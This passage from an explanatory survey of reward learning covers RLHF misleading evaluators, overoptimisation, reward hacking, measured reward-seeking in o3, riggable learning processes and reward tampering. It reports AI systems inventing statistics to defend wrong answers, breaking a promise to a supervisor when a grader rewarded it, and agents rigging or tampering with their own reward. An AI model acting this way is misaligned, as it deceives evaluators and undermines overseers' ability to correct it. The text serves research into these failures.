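The models' accuracy barely changed, but they got better at arguing for wrong answers, for instance by inventing statistics and reasoning more consistently. Their wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't putting in less effort. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the training signal was the cause.

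This evidence has serious problems. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports from an examination of the code that training had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were given none of the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check whether its answers were right.

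Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. With the original set-up, the learned reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. With a newer language model, full passages and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the learned reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. The original study's first author replied that judges in earlier work had not seen whole passages either, but had other help.

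The increases in the table are real measurements of how people judged these models, but they are poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, because the training came close to an extreme case of partial observation in which nothing in the reward depended on the passage. The critics accept the general danger and say that optimising for feedback from a product's own users has already led to misleading behaviour.

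### Differences that people overlook

Evaluators can also miss things that are in plain view. Someone with three minutes for a long answer will notice bad grammar sooner than a subtle factual error. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by letting the β of the Boltzmann formula vary from one comparison to the next. The log odds that a person prefers the first answer are

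ℓ = η + β · Δ

where Δ is how much better the first answer is after full consideration, β is how much attention the relevant difference gets, and η (eta) covers habits such as favouring the longer answer. A vote near 50:50 can mean that the answers are equally good (Δ is near 0) or that people overlooked a large difference (β is near 0). The Bradley–Terry model treats both as a small difference in reward. For safety this is the wrong way round, since a subtly harmful answer is one whose flaw gets little attention.

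Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. A's advantages are hard to see, so it beats each of the others only 60 per cent of the time. C's weakness compared with B is obvious, so B beats C 88 per cent of the time. In every pair, the better answer wins more often than it loses. But if people see every pair equally often, A's Borda count (its average share of wins) is 0.60 and B's is (0.40 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.64, so the learned reward puts B first.

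More votes will not correct this. Xing proves that a learner cannot separate reward from attention and habit using votes alone, just as it cannot separate a reward from a planner using behaviour alone. Even when the learner knows how attentive people are, halving their attention roughly quadruples the number of votes it needs to tell which of two answers is better, at least when the signal is weak.

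If attention varies like this, votes should contain cycles that no single list of scores can reproduce. Xing looked for them in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models. Cycles made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds, while chance alone would produce 2.5 per cent on average (p = 0.008). The excess is small, and it weakens when ties count as half a win each. Pooling people with different aims can also produce cycles, so the result doesn't show that inattention is the cause.

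Response times might help distinguish a close call from a hidden difference. In an older experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was nearer a target angle. They took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference. This may not carry over to judging chatbots, because someone who misses a factual error may answer quickly and confidently.

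### Judging after the consequences

Another approach is to ask people later, when they know how things turned out. A customer who asks a shopping chatbot for an 8K television may be pleased to hear that one is in stock, then disappointed to find that it isn't 8K. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls the first judgement *foresight*, because the customer must predict how the purchase will go, and the second *hindsight*. The chatbot's answer can distort the prediction, so training on foresight rewards the chatbot for raising false hopes.

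Waiting for real purchases would be slow, and letting people suffer bad advice raises ethical problems, so Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences. A large language model played the customer. It chose a product after talking to the chatbot, learned whether the product met the customer's needs, and only then compared two chatbots' service. The simulated outcome must not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. Then, even if the simulation is inaccurate, the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

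Two hundred people tested the trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios, with half the people using each version. True utility was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For buying a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
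| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots seemed equally good from their immediate ratings alone, but people advised by the first would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

These results suggest that the timing of feedback can matter a great deal even when its form stays the same. Both chatbots learned from comparisons, and participants used the same five-point scale before and after learning the outcome. But the study did not compare forms of feedback, so it can't show that timing generally matters more than form. In Lang and colleagues' model, switching from comparisons to ratings would not help by itself, because an evaluator who thinks a silent log is worth −2 would rate it accordingly.

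Waiting helped in the shopping study because it gave people more information, but there are other ways to provide that. The white lines in the robot-hand video gave people better information straight away. A late judgement is no better than an early one if the failure is still hidden. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing further, so anyone the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase would have had no reason to lower their rating. The products also had a short list of known features, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss the consequences of advice that unfolds over many stages.

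### Help from another AI

Evaluators could also use an AI assistant to find what they would otherwise miss. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan is safe or a model is lying. Without help, groups of three people deciding by vote were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and one of the AI models tested was right 65.3 per cent of the time. Because the groups and the model made different mistakes, someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78 per cent of the time.

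The team tried two kinds of help. The first showed people three possible answers with reasons, in random order. The second split the question into parts, filled in those the AI was confident about, and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 per cent with the first and 64.5 per cent with the second. People's accuracy rose on questions the AI got right when working alone, but on those it got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent with the first kind of help and from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent with the second.

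This is worse for reward learning than the overall figures suggest. A policy gains from any error its judges miss, and people add most to an AI judge when they catch its mistakes. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people's accuracy was 89.7 per cent without help, and 81.2 and 84.9 per cent with it. The comparisons are observational, so they don't prove that the help caused the lower accuracy.

*READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small pilot in which four people rated a scientific paper with the help of one AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement could mean that the critique was informative,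 or that it anchored everyone to the same view.

Details of the larger study suggest why the help did so little. The version that split up questions was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on one set of factual questions it filled in 96 per cent of the parts itself, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Showing people alternatives did not make them much more critical either. On a test of spotting lies, when the AI's first choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time.

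## When a policy is optimised against the learned reward

A reward model that accurately predicts people's answers can guide a policy badly, even when those people see everything that matters and judge it well. Developers usually measure accuracy on trajectories like those the reward model was trained on. Policy training then searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that was rare or absent in that data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

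### One overrated route

Suppose the muddy robot has a third route to the door, behind a floor lamp. This route takes 5 steps and avoids the rug, but the robot smashes the lamp, a loss of 100 points for the household. The true reward for the route is 50 − 5 − 100 = −55. The robot's starting policy crosses the rug on 80 per cent of trips, goes round it on 19.9 per cent and goes behind the lamp on 0.1 per cent. The reward model scores the first two routes correctly, at 31 and 42. But no recording shows the lamp falling, so the model scores the lamp route at 45.

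The lamp route appears in only 0.2 per cent of random pairs of trips, so a test on such pairs would find almost no errors. The robot can optimise against the learned reward simply by drawing n candidate routes from its starting policy and taking the one with the highest learned reward. This method is called *best-of-n sampling*, and a larger n means stronger optimisation.

| Candidates (n) | Chance of taking the lamp route | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
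|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 33.2 | 33.1 |
| 10 | 1% | 40.8 | 39.9 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 42.3 | 32.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43.9 | −19.3 |

With 10 candidates, optimisation helps because the robot usually finds the way round. With 1,000, the robot usually breaks the lamp, even though the learned reward is higher. This is *overoptimisation*, which means optimising a policy so strongly for the learned reward that the true reward falls.

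### A definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the policies' average total rewards under each function. In other words, a change of policy can improve the proxy (the reward used in training) while making the true reward worse.

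In their example, a robot can clean any of three rooms, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply picks a set of rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

Their main theorem is that if the robot may choose at random between actions, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. In the lamp example, suppose a proxy gives the lamp route 0, crossing the rug 5 and going round 10, which is the correct order. A policy that goes round 70 per cent of the time and breaks the lamp otherwise scores 7 on the proxy, so it beats crossing, but its true reward is 12.9, far below the 31 for crossing. To avoid every such reversal, the proxy would have to give crossing about 8.87, which would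 make it the true reward on a different scale.

Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy does not help. But for any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

The definition counts any reversal, however small or unlikely to be found in training. Skalse and colleagues accept that this is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that a better definition would separate reasonable proxies from unrelated ones and set a threshold for the true reward, below which hacking has occurred. If the household set the threshold at the starting policy's 33.1 points, best-of-10 would pass and best-of-100 would narrowly fail.

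### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they replaced human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they called the *gold* reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

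They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence between its output probabilities and those of the starting policy. The gold reward, set to 0 at the start, followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α (alpha) describes the initial gains and β how quickly they erode. This β is unrelated to the one in the Boltzmann formula. With best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails for very small d. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

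Gao and colleagues relate the two coefficients to different forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. In one form, the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise. If the reward and the noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, only 1 point above average in true reward. Noise like this makes gains smaller than they look but never turns them into losses. They attribute the eventual fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the data, so the reward model keeps scoring them higher even when extra length no longer helps.

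Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but it did not overoptimise more. However, the team tested only two policy sizes. They found that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold reward at any given distance from that policy. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

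The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so these curves do not show the effect of the errors people make when they judge what they cannot fully see. The policies were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO when an AI judge's preferences replace the gold reward. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

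### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma), and the average gain over the starting policy is at most

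σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the designers allow, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the policy has no information about the rest. Even the best of N random draws from a bell curve is only about σ · √(2 · log N) above the average.

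The practical advice is to let K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. A smaller K wastes information, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. The benefit of more data therefore grows slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and three sizes of proxy. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. Log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. Here too, a model produced all the labels.

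### Training a fresh policy on an old reward

A policy can behave well even when its learned reward is flawed. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a policy and a reward model together, as is usual, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy often scored much worse than the first on the true reward, which the researchers knew because they had simulated the preferences.

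In one experiment, a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah trained for different lengths of time between rounds of comparisons, with the number of comparisons held fixed. Longer training made the original policies perform better and fresh ones perform worse. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that, with long training, nearly all the recordings showed good running, so the reward model had few examples of the steps between flailing and running, which a fresh policy has to learn first. They did not find the same trend in their small grid worlds.

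One of those grid worlds had two rooms and rewarded the agent for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, so the reward model's scores there were almost arbitrary and sometimes very high. Some newly trained policies optimised for these high scores and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models fixed this, because they rarely made the same mistake in the same place. The original policies performed about equally well with one reward model or five, so testing only the original policies would not have revealed the difference.

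These environments were simple, and it is unclear whether the same fixes work at a larger scale. But the problem matters to anyone who reuses a reward model, as the *Rufus-Air* recipe does, because success in training one policy is only weak evidence that the model will train another well.

### Crediting the wrong feature

A reward model can also go wrong by crediting a feature that merely accompanies good behaviour. This is *causal confusion*. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied it in three simulated robot tasks, with 52,326 comparisons per task:

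| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor training was not the explanation, because the failed policies scored higher on the learned reward than the successful ones did.

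In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction, rather than moving it closer to the mouth. The two are equivalent until the spoon reaches the mouth, but after that the learned reward keeps rising as the robot moves the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the data, and the trained arm folded up and spun.

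Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs. Leaving out relevant inputs was worse. When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97 to 4 per cent. A policy that also could not observe the food, but was trained on the true reward, succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

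Errors in the simulated preferences also made the policies worse, often without lowering the reward models' test accuracy. Some reward models with 99.5 per cent accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5 per cent. Tien and colleagues tried penalising policies for leaving the range of the training data, but performance got even worse because the policies learned to exploit the penalty too.

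A recent remedy is to ask people for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to pick up a box big enough for toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one blue, so the choices fit a preference for size or for red equally well. If the person adds "because it picks up the large box", the learner can use that reason to identify size as the feature that matters.

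Their method represents each trajectory and each reason as a vector. It splits the trajectory's vector into a part along the reason's direction and a remainder, and trains the first part to explain the choice. A strict version also pushes the remainders of the two trajectories towards equal scores. A looser version only encourages the trajectories' scores to differ more along the reason's direction than in the remainders.

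Hwang and colleagues report that the method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as others when conditions changed, such as when they swapped the colours of the boxes, and performed up to twice as well on new tasks. The method depends on people giving their real and complete reasons. If a resident prefers a trip because it was quick and kept the rug clean, but mentions only the speed, the strict version trains the reward model to treat the two trips as equal in everything else, including the mud.

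### Fresh comparisons and reward repair

The most common remedy is to keep collecting comparisons of the current policy's behaviour, because optimisation leads the policy to the reward model's worst mistakes, which people can then correct. Only about two in 1,000 random pairs of trips by the starting policy would include the lamp route. After best-of-1,000 optimisation, the robot takes that route on 63 per cent of trips, so the first few comparisons would expose the error.

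Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If designers divide the same total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final gold reward rises by

β · d · log k

Ten rounds therefore add 2.3 · β · d, and going from ten to twenty adds only another 0.7 · β · d. This calculation assumes that fresh data does not reduce the losses from noise and that α and β stay the same from round to round. The team did not test the calculation. Aouad and colleagues' limit does not apply here, because it assumes that designers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards.

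Fresh comparisons cover only mistakes that the current policy has already exposed, so after people correct one overrated route, a rarer one may appear. Outside a simulator, a lamp has to break before anyone can object. Comparing two trips that both break the lamp gives the learner little information about whether lamps matter, and evaluators who cannot see the damage will approve the same behaviour again. A policy may also influence the comparisons that people make later.

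Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, address the problem of uninformative pairs. Their method starts with a hand-written reward and learns a correction g, so that the new reward is

r_new = r_written + g

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward. People then compare the policy's trajectories with those of a *reference policy*, such as an older controller, which need not be very good. They therefore compare each new exploit with ordinary behaviour.

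The method keeps g close to zero wherever the written reward already ranks a pair correctly. When the written reward gets a pair wrong, for example by giving the lamp route 45 and going round 42, the learner could raise the second score or lower the first. The method favours lowering the score of the rejected trajectory, on the assumption that hand-written rewards mostly fail by overrating something. This bias weakens over the rounds, so the method can still correct other kinds of error.

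On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, the method matched or beat learning a reward from scratch and other ways of repairing a reward, and it needed far fewer comparisons. A formula generated the preferences, so the tests do not show how well the method works when real people make mistakes. The method also needs a written reward that is mostly right, which is easier to provide for traffic control than for a helpful conversation.

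### Policies that pursue the grader's approval

So far, the policy has only stumbled on behaviour that the reward model overrates. A capable language model could instead work out what its *grader* rewards and aim for that. A grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a reward model or an automatic test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour.

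*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) explains that reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. The boat that circled in the lagoon hacked its reward without having any concept of reward. A coding model is reward-seeking but not hacking if it considers cheating on its tests, decides that a grader would probably notice, and does the task properly.

The second model is hard to detect because it behaves just like one whose goal is to do the task properly. It is also hard to correct. If it predicts the grader's judgements accurately, it gets high rewards, so training does not penalise it and new comparisons do not reveal a problem.

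To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One set described a grader that rewards some feature f and developers who prefer the opposite, and the other set reversed these preferences. The *grader gap* is

rate of f when the grader rewards f − rate of f when the developers prefer f

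A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap.

The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then needed it to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 9 per cent if they said it rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

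In tests of coding style, the gap also tended to grow when the grader was one of the two parties, but changed little when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and developers. The size of the trend varied between tests. To check the method, the team applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The team's companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that a second model with a weaker tendency to cheat showed a much smaller increase.

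This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader affected these models' behaviour, but weaker evidence about learning from human preferences, because the documents described automatic graders for tasks with checkable answers. The effect may not extend to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher writing as vigji tried to reproduce it in the open model Olmo 3, using versions from before and after reinforcement learning on such tasks, and did not find it.

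The variety of the training tasks may explain such differences. A habit that works on one kind of task gains strength only from that kind, while reasoning about what the grader will reward can succeed on all of them. Suppose each success multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.1, there are 200 successes, and grader-reasoning starts with a millionth of the weight of any habit. With only one kind of task, both grow equally, so grader-reasoning still has a millionth of the habit's weight at the end. If the successes are spread evenly over ten kinds, each habit grows from 20 of them and grader-reasoning from all 200, so it ends with about 28 times the weight of any habit.

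A more careful toy model in *Physics of RL* also supports the hypothesis that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to test such arguments. It presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and checks it across different training pipelines and models. Varied training is also the usual remedy for causal confusion, because it breaks up misleading correlations, so if the hypothesis is right, treating causal confusion this way may encourage reward-seeking.

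## When the learner can influence what it will be taught

A reward-seeking policy aims at whatever its grader rewards, but an agent that is still learning its reward function can also score well by influencing which reward function it ends up with, like the robot that asks whichever resident cares least about rugs. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the theory for an agent that learns and optimises over a single lifetime. They found that such an agent may ask pointless questions, refuse to ask useful ones, or accept a guaranteed loss to end up with an easier goal.

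### What counts as a learning process

Their definition is very broad. A complete *history* h is everything the agent did and observed from start to finish. A *learning process* ρ (rho) is any rule that turns a history into probabilities for reward functions:

P(R | h, ρ)

"Adopt whatever goal is on this sheet of paper" is a learning process by this definition, even if the agent is holding the pencil.

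The agent's score is the reward it earns under the reward function it has learned by the end. It therefore chooses the policy π that maximises

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) · Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

The first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. The history h appears twice after the first sum because it determines both how well the agent did and which reward function the agent is judged by. The agent can therefore raise V by doing well, or by steering what it learns towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

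The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career, so the child gets a reward of 10 if it learns the banker's reward function and 1 if it learns the doctor's.

A process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot change, on average, which reward function it will learn. Let e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R be the average reward function after history h. Then

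Σ P(h | π) · e(h)

must be the same for every policy π, and this must hold from every point the agent could reach. Otherwise the process is *riggable*. *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020), the team's plain-language account, connects this to a basic rule of probability, that nobody can expect in advance that evidence will move their beliefs in a particular direction. If a tossed coin decides the reward function, looking at the coin leaves the expectation at 50:50. Turning it to heads does not.

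A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. Formally, there must be a rule η (eta) that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment μ (mu), such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | μ, η) · P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over environments. The agent's history then affects only its beliefs about which environment it is in.

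The child's process can fall into any of these classes, depending on what the child believes about its parents:

| What the child believes | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50:50 | Banker or doctor, 50:50 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss | Banker or doctor, 50:50 | Banker or doctor, 50:50 | Unriggable, but influenceable |
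| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

In the last row, the child chooses its own career by choosing whom to ask. Less extreme beliefs also make the process riggable. If the mother is 60 per cent likely to say banker and the father 40 per cent, asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 and asking him is worth 4.6. The child will ask the mother, even if the father knows the child better.

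The middle row is influenceable because no fact about the family determines which career is right. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father doctor. In that family, the answer of whichever parent the child asks would make the named career certainly right. The right career therefore depends on whom the child asks, although the child cannot predict which parent would say banker.

### An unriggable process that the agent can reverse

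Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show why this matters. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded for a black win if it plays white and for a white win if it plays black. Each reward function has a 50 per cent chance with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and then deliberately loses.

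If the learning process is unriggable, the agent cannot make one reward function more likely overall, but it may still be able to arrange to learn each reward function in the circumstances where that function is easiest to satisfy.

The team also proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that a weaker form of the converse holds. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same probabilities of observations and the same average reward function after every history. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough.

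This is a weaker reassurance than it sounds. To rewrite the middle row of the table, Armstrong and colleagues assign these reward functions, where R_B is the banker's and R_D the doctor's:

- Both parents would say banker: 1.5 · R_B − 0.5 · R_D
- Both would say doctor: 1.5 · R_D − 0.5 · R_B
- They would disagree: 0.5 · R_B + 0.5 · R_D

If the mother says banker, the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the average of the first and third reward functions is exactly R_B. But the first reward function counts success as a doctor against the child, which neither parent meant. The rewritten process also has the same best policies as the original, so a chess player whose process was rewritten this way would still lose on purpose.

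*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) points out that the uninfluenceable version is stable when the agent learns something extra, but the original is not. If the child in the middle row overhears that its mother favours banking and its father medicine, it moves to the bottom row and can choose its answer.

### Accepting a certain loss

Suppose asking the mother in the bottom row subtracts 1 point under both reward functions. Asking her then earns 9 points instead of 10 under the banker's reward function, and 0 instead of 1 under the doctor's, so an agent with either one fixed would ask the father. The child still asks the mother, because that leads to 9 points as a banker, while asking the father leads to 1 point as a doctor.

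Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if some other policy is guaranteed to do better under every reward function the agent might learn. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. For any riggable process, the reward functions can be relabeled, replacing each with another while preserving how they mix, so that the best policy does. The structure of a riggable process therefore cannot rule out a certain loss, and whether the agent accepts one depends on the particular reward functions.

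### The child in a gridworld

The team then trained agents in a small grid with two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function, reaching the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor's, and every step subtracts 0.1. The agent asks a parent by walking to them, and the father is nearer. If it asks neither parent, the two reward functions remain equally probable under the learning process.

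They compared a standard agent with a *counterfactual* agent, for which the correct reward function is the one it would have learned by walking straight to the mother. They also used this reward function to measure the true value of each agent's behaviour.

| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Value by its own count | True value | Counterfactual agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
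| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but her answer counts only if the agent goes to hear it, which wastes four steps. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money.

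In the second case, the standard agent knows that either parent would tell it to become a doctor. If it asks, it will be committed to a reward function worth at most 0.7 after the detour. Without asking, it values the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, so it avoids the question.

In the third case, the learning process is unriggable but influenceable. The standard agent asks the father because he is closer, and it earns 5.2 if his answer is right. But the parents disagree half the time, and then it earns −0.3 by the mother's standard, so its true average is 2.45. This loss depends on the designers' decision that the mother is right. The refusal to ask is stronger evidence of a problem, because both parents would have given the same answer. When the agents believed that the parents always agree but did not know which answer they would give, both kinds of agent settled on the same policy, worth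 5.2.

### The counterfactual remedy

The counterfactual agent illustrates a general method. Designers choose a default policy d and define the right reward function in each environment by what the original process would have learned if the agent had followed d:

P(R | μ, η_d) = Σ P(h | d, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent whose goal is whatever somebody will have written in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the message itself and so choose its own goal. If its goal is instead what somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on, a message it writes itself is no evidence about that goal. Defining the goal by this kind of counterfactual makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

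But the designers must settle much in advance, including the default policy and what counts as "asking" or as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process at run time, it is almost certainly riggable, because the agent can influence their changes. This is a serious drawback for interactive learning, which depends on people's corrections. The team suggests looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to modify.

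Small additions can also make a sound learning process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that admits users to the private part of a forum if they know a password. Its learning process remains uninfluenceable if it asks users for the password. But once the bot can send messages, it can tell users the password while appearing to ask for it, and then reward itself for admitting them.

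An uninfluenceable process can still learn the wrong thing. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death and can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. Asking a guard at random and believing the answer is a valid learning process, although the answer may be false. If the AI instead tries to find out which guard is honest before asking, it can rig the process by stopping its investigation when it expects an inconvenient answer. A comment on the post adds that an agent with the fixed goal of making its teacher smile is trivially unriggable but has a strong incentive to drug the teacher.

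### Tampering with the reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study a closely related problem, in which an agent can interfere with the reward function while it is running. *Comparing reward learning reward tampering formalisms* (2020) shows how to translate between the theories of reward learning and reward tampering by dividing observations into data about the reward function and states that the reward function scores.

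In Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, the main example is an agent that should collect diamonds. Its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The user corrects this if the agent passes by, but the agent can also step on two switches that change the reward for each object. The team worked out what several ideal agents would do:

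| Agent | What it maximises | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Rewards from whatever reward function is running at each moment | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything |
| Current reward, foreseeing changes | Today's reward function, knowing that later actions may serve a different one | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Current reward, ignoring changes | Today's reward function, planning as if it will never change | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches, and collects diamonds after the correction |
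| Direct learner | The true reward, treating the user's correction as evidence | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | The reward function that would have resulted from a safe default policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

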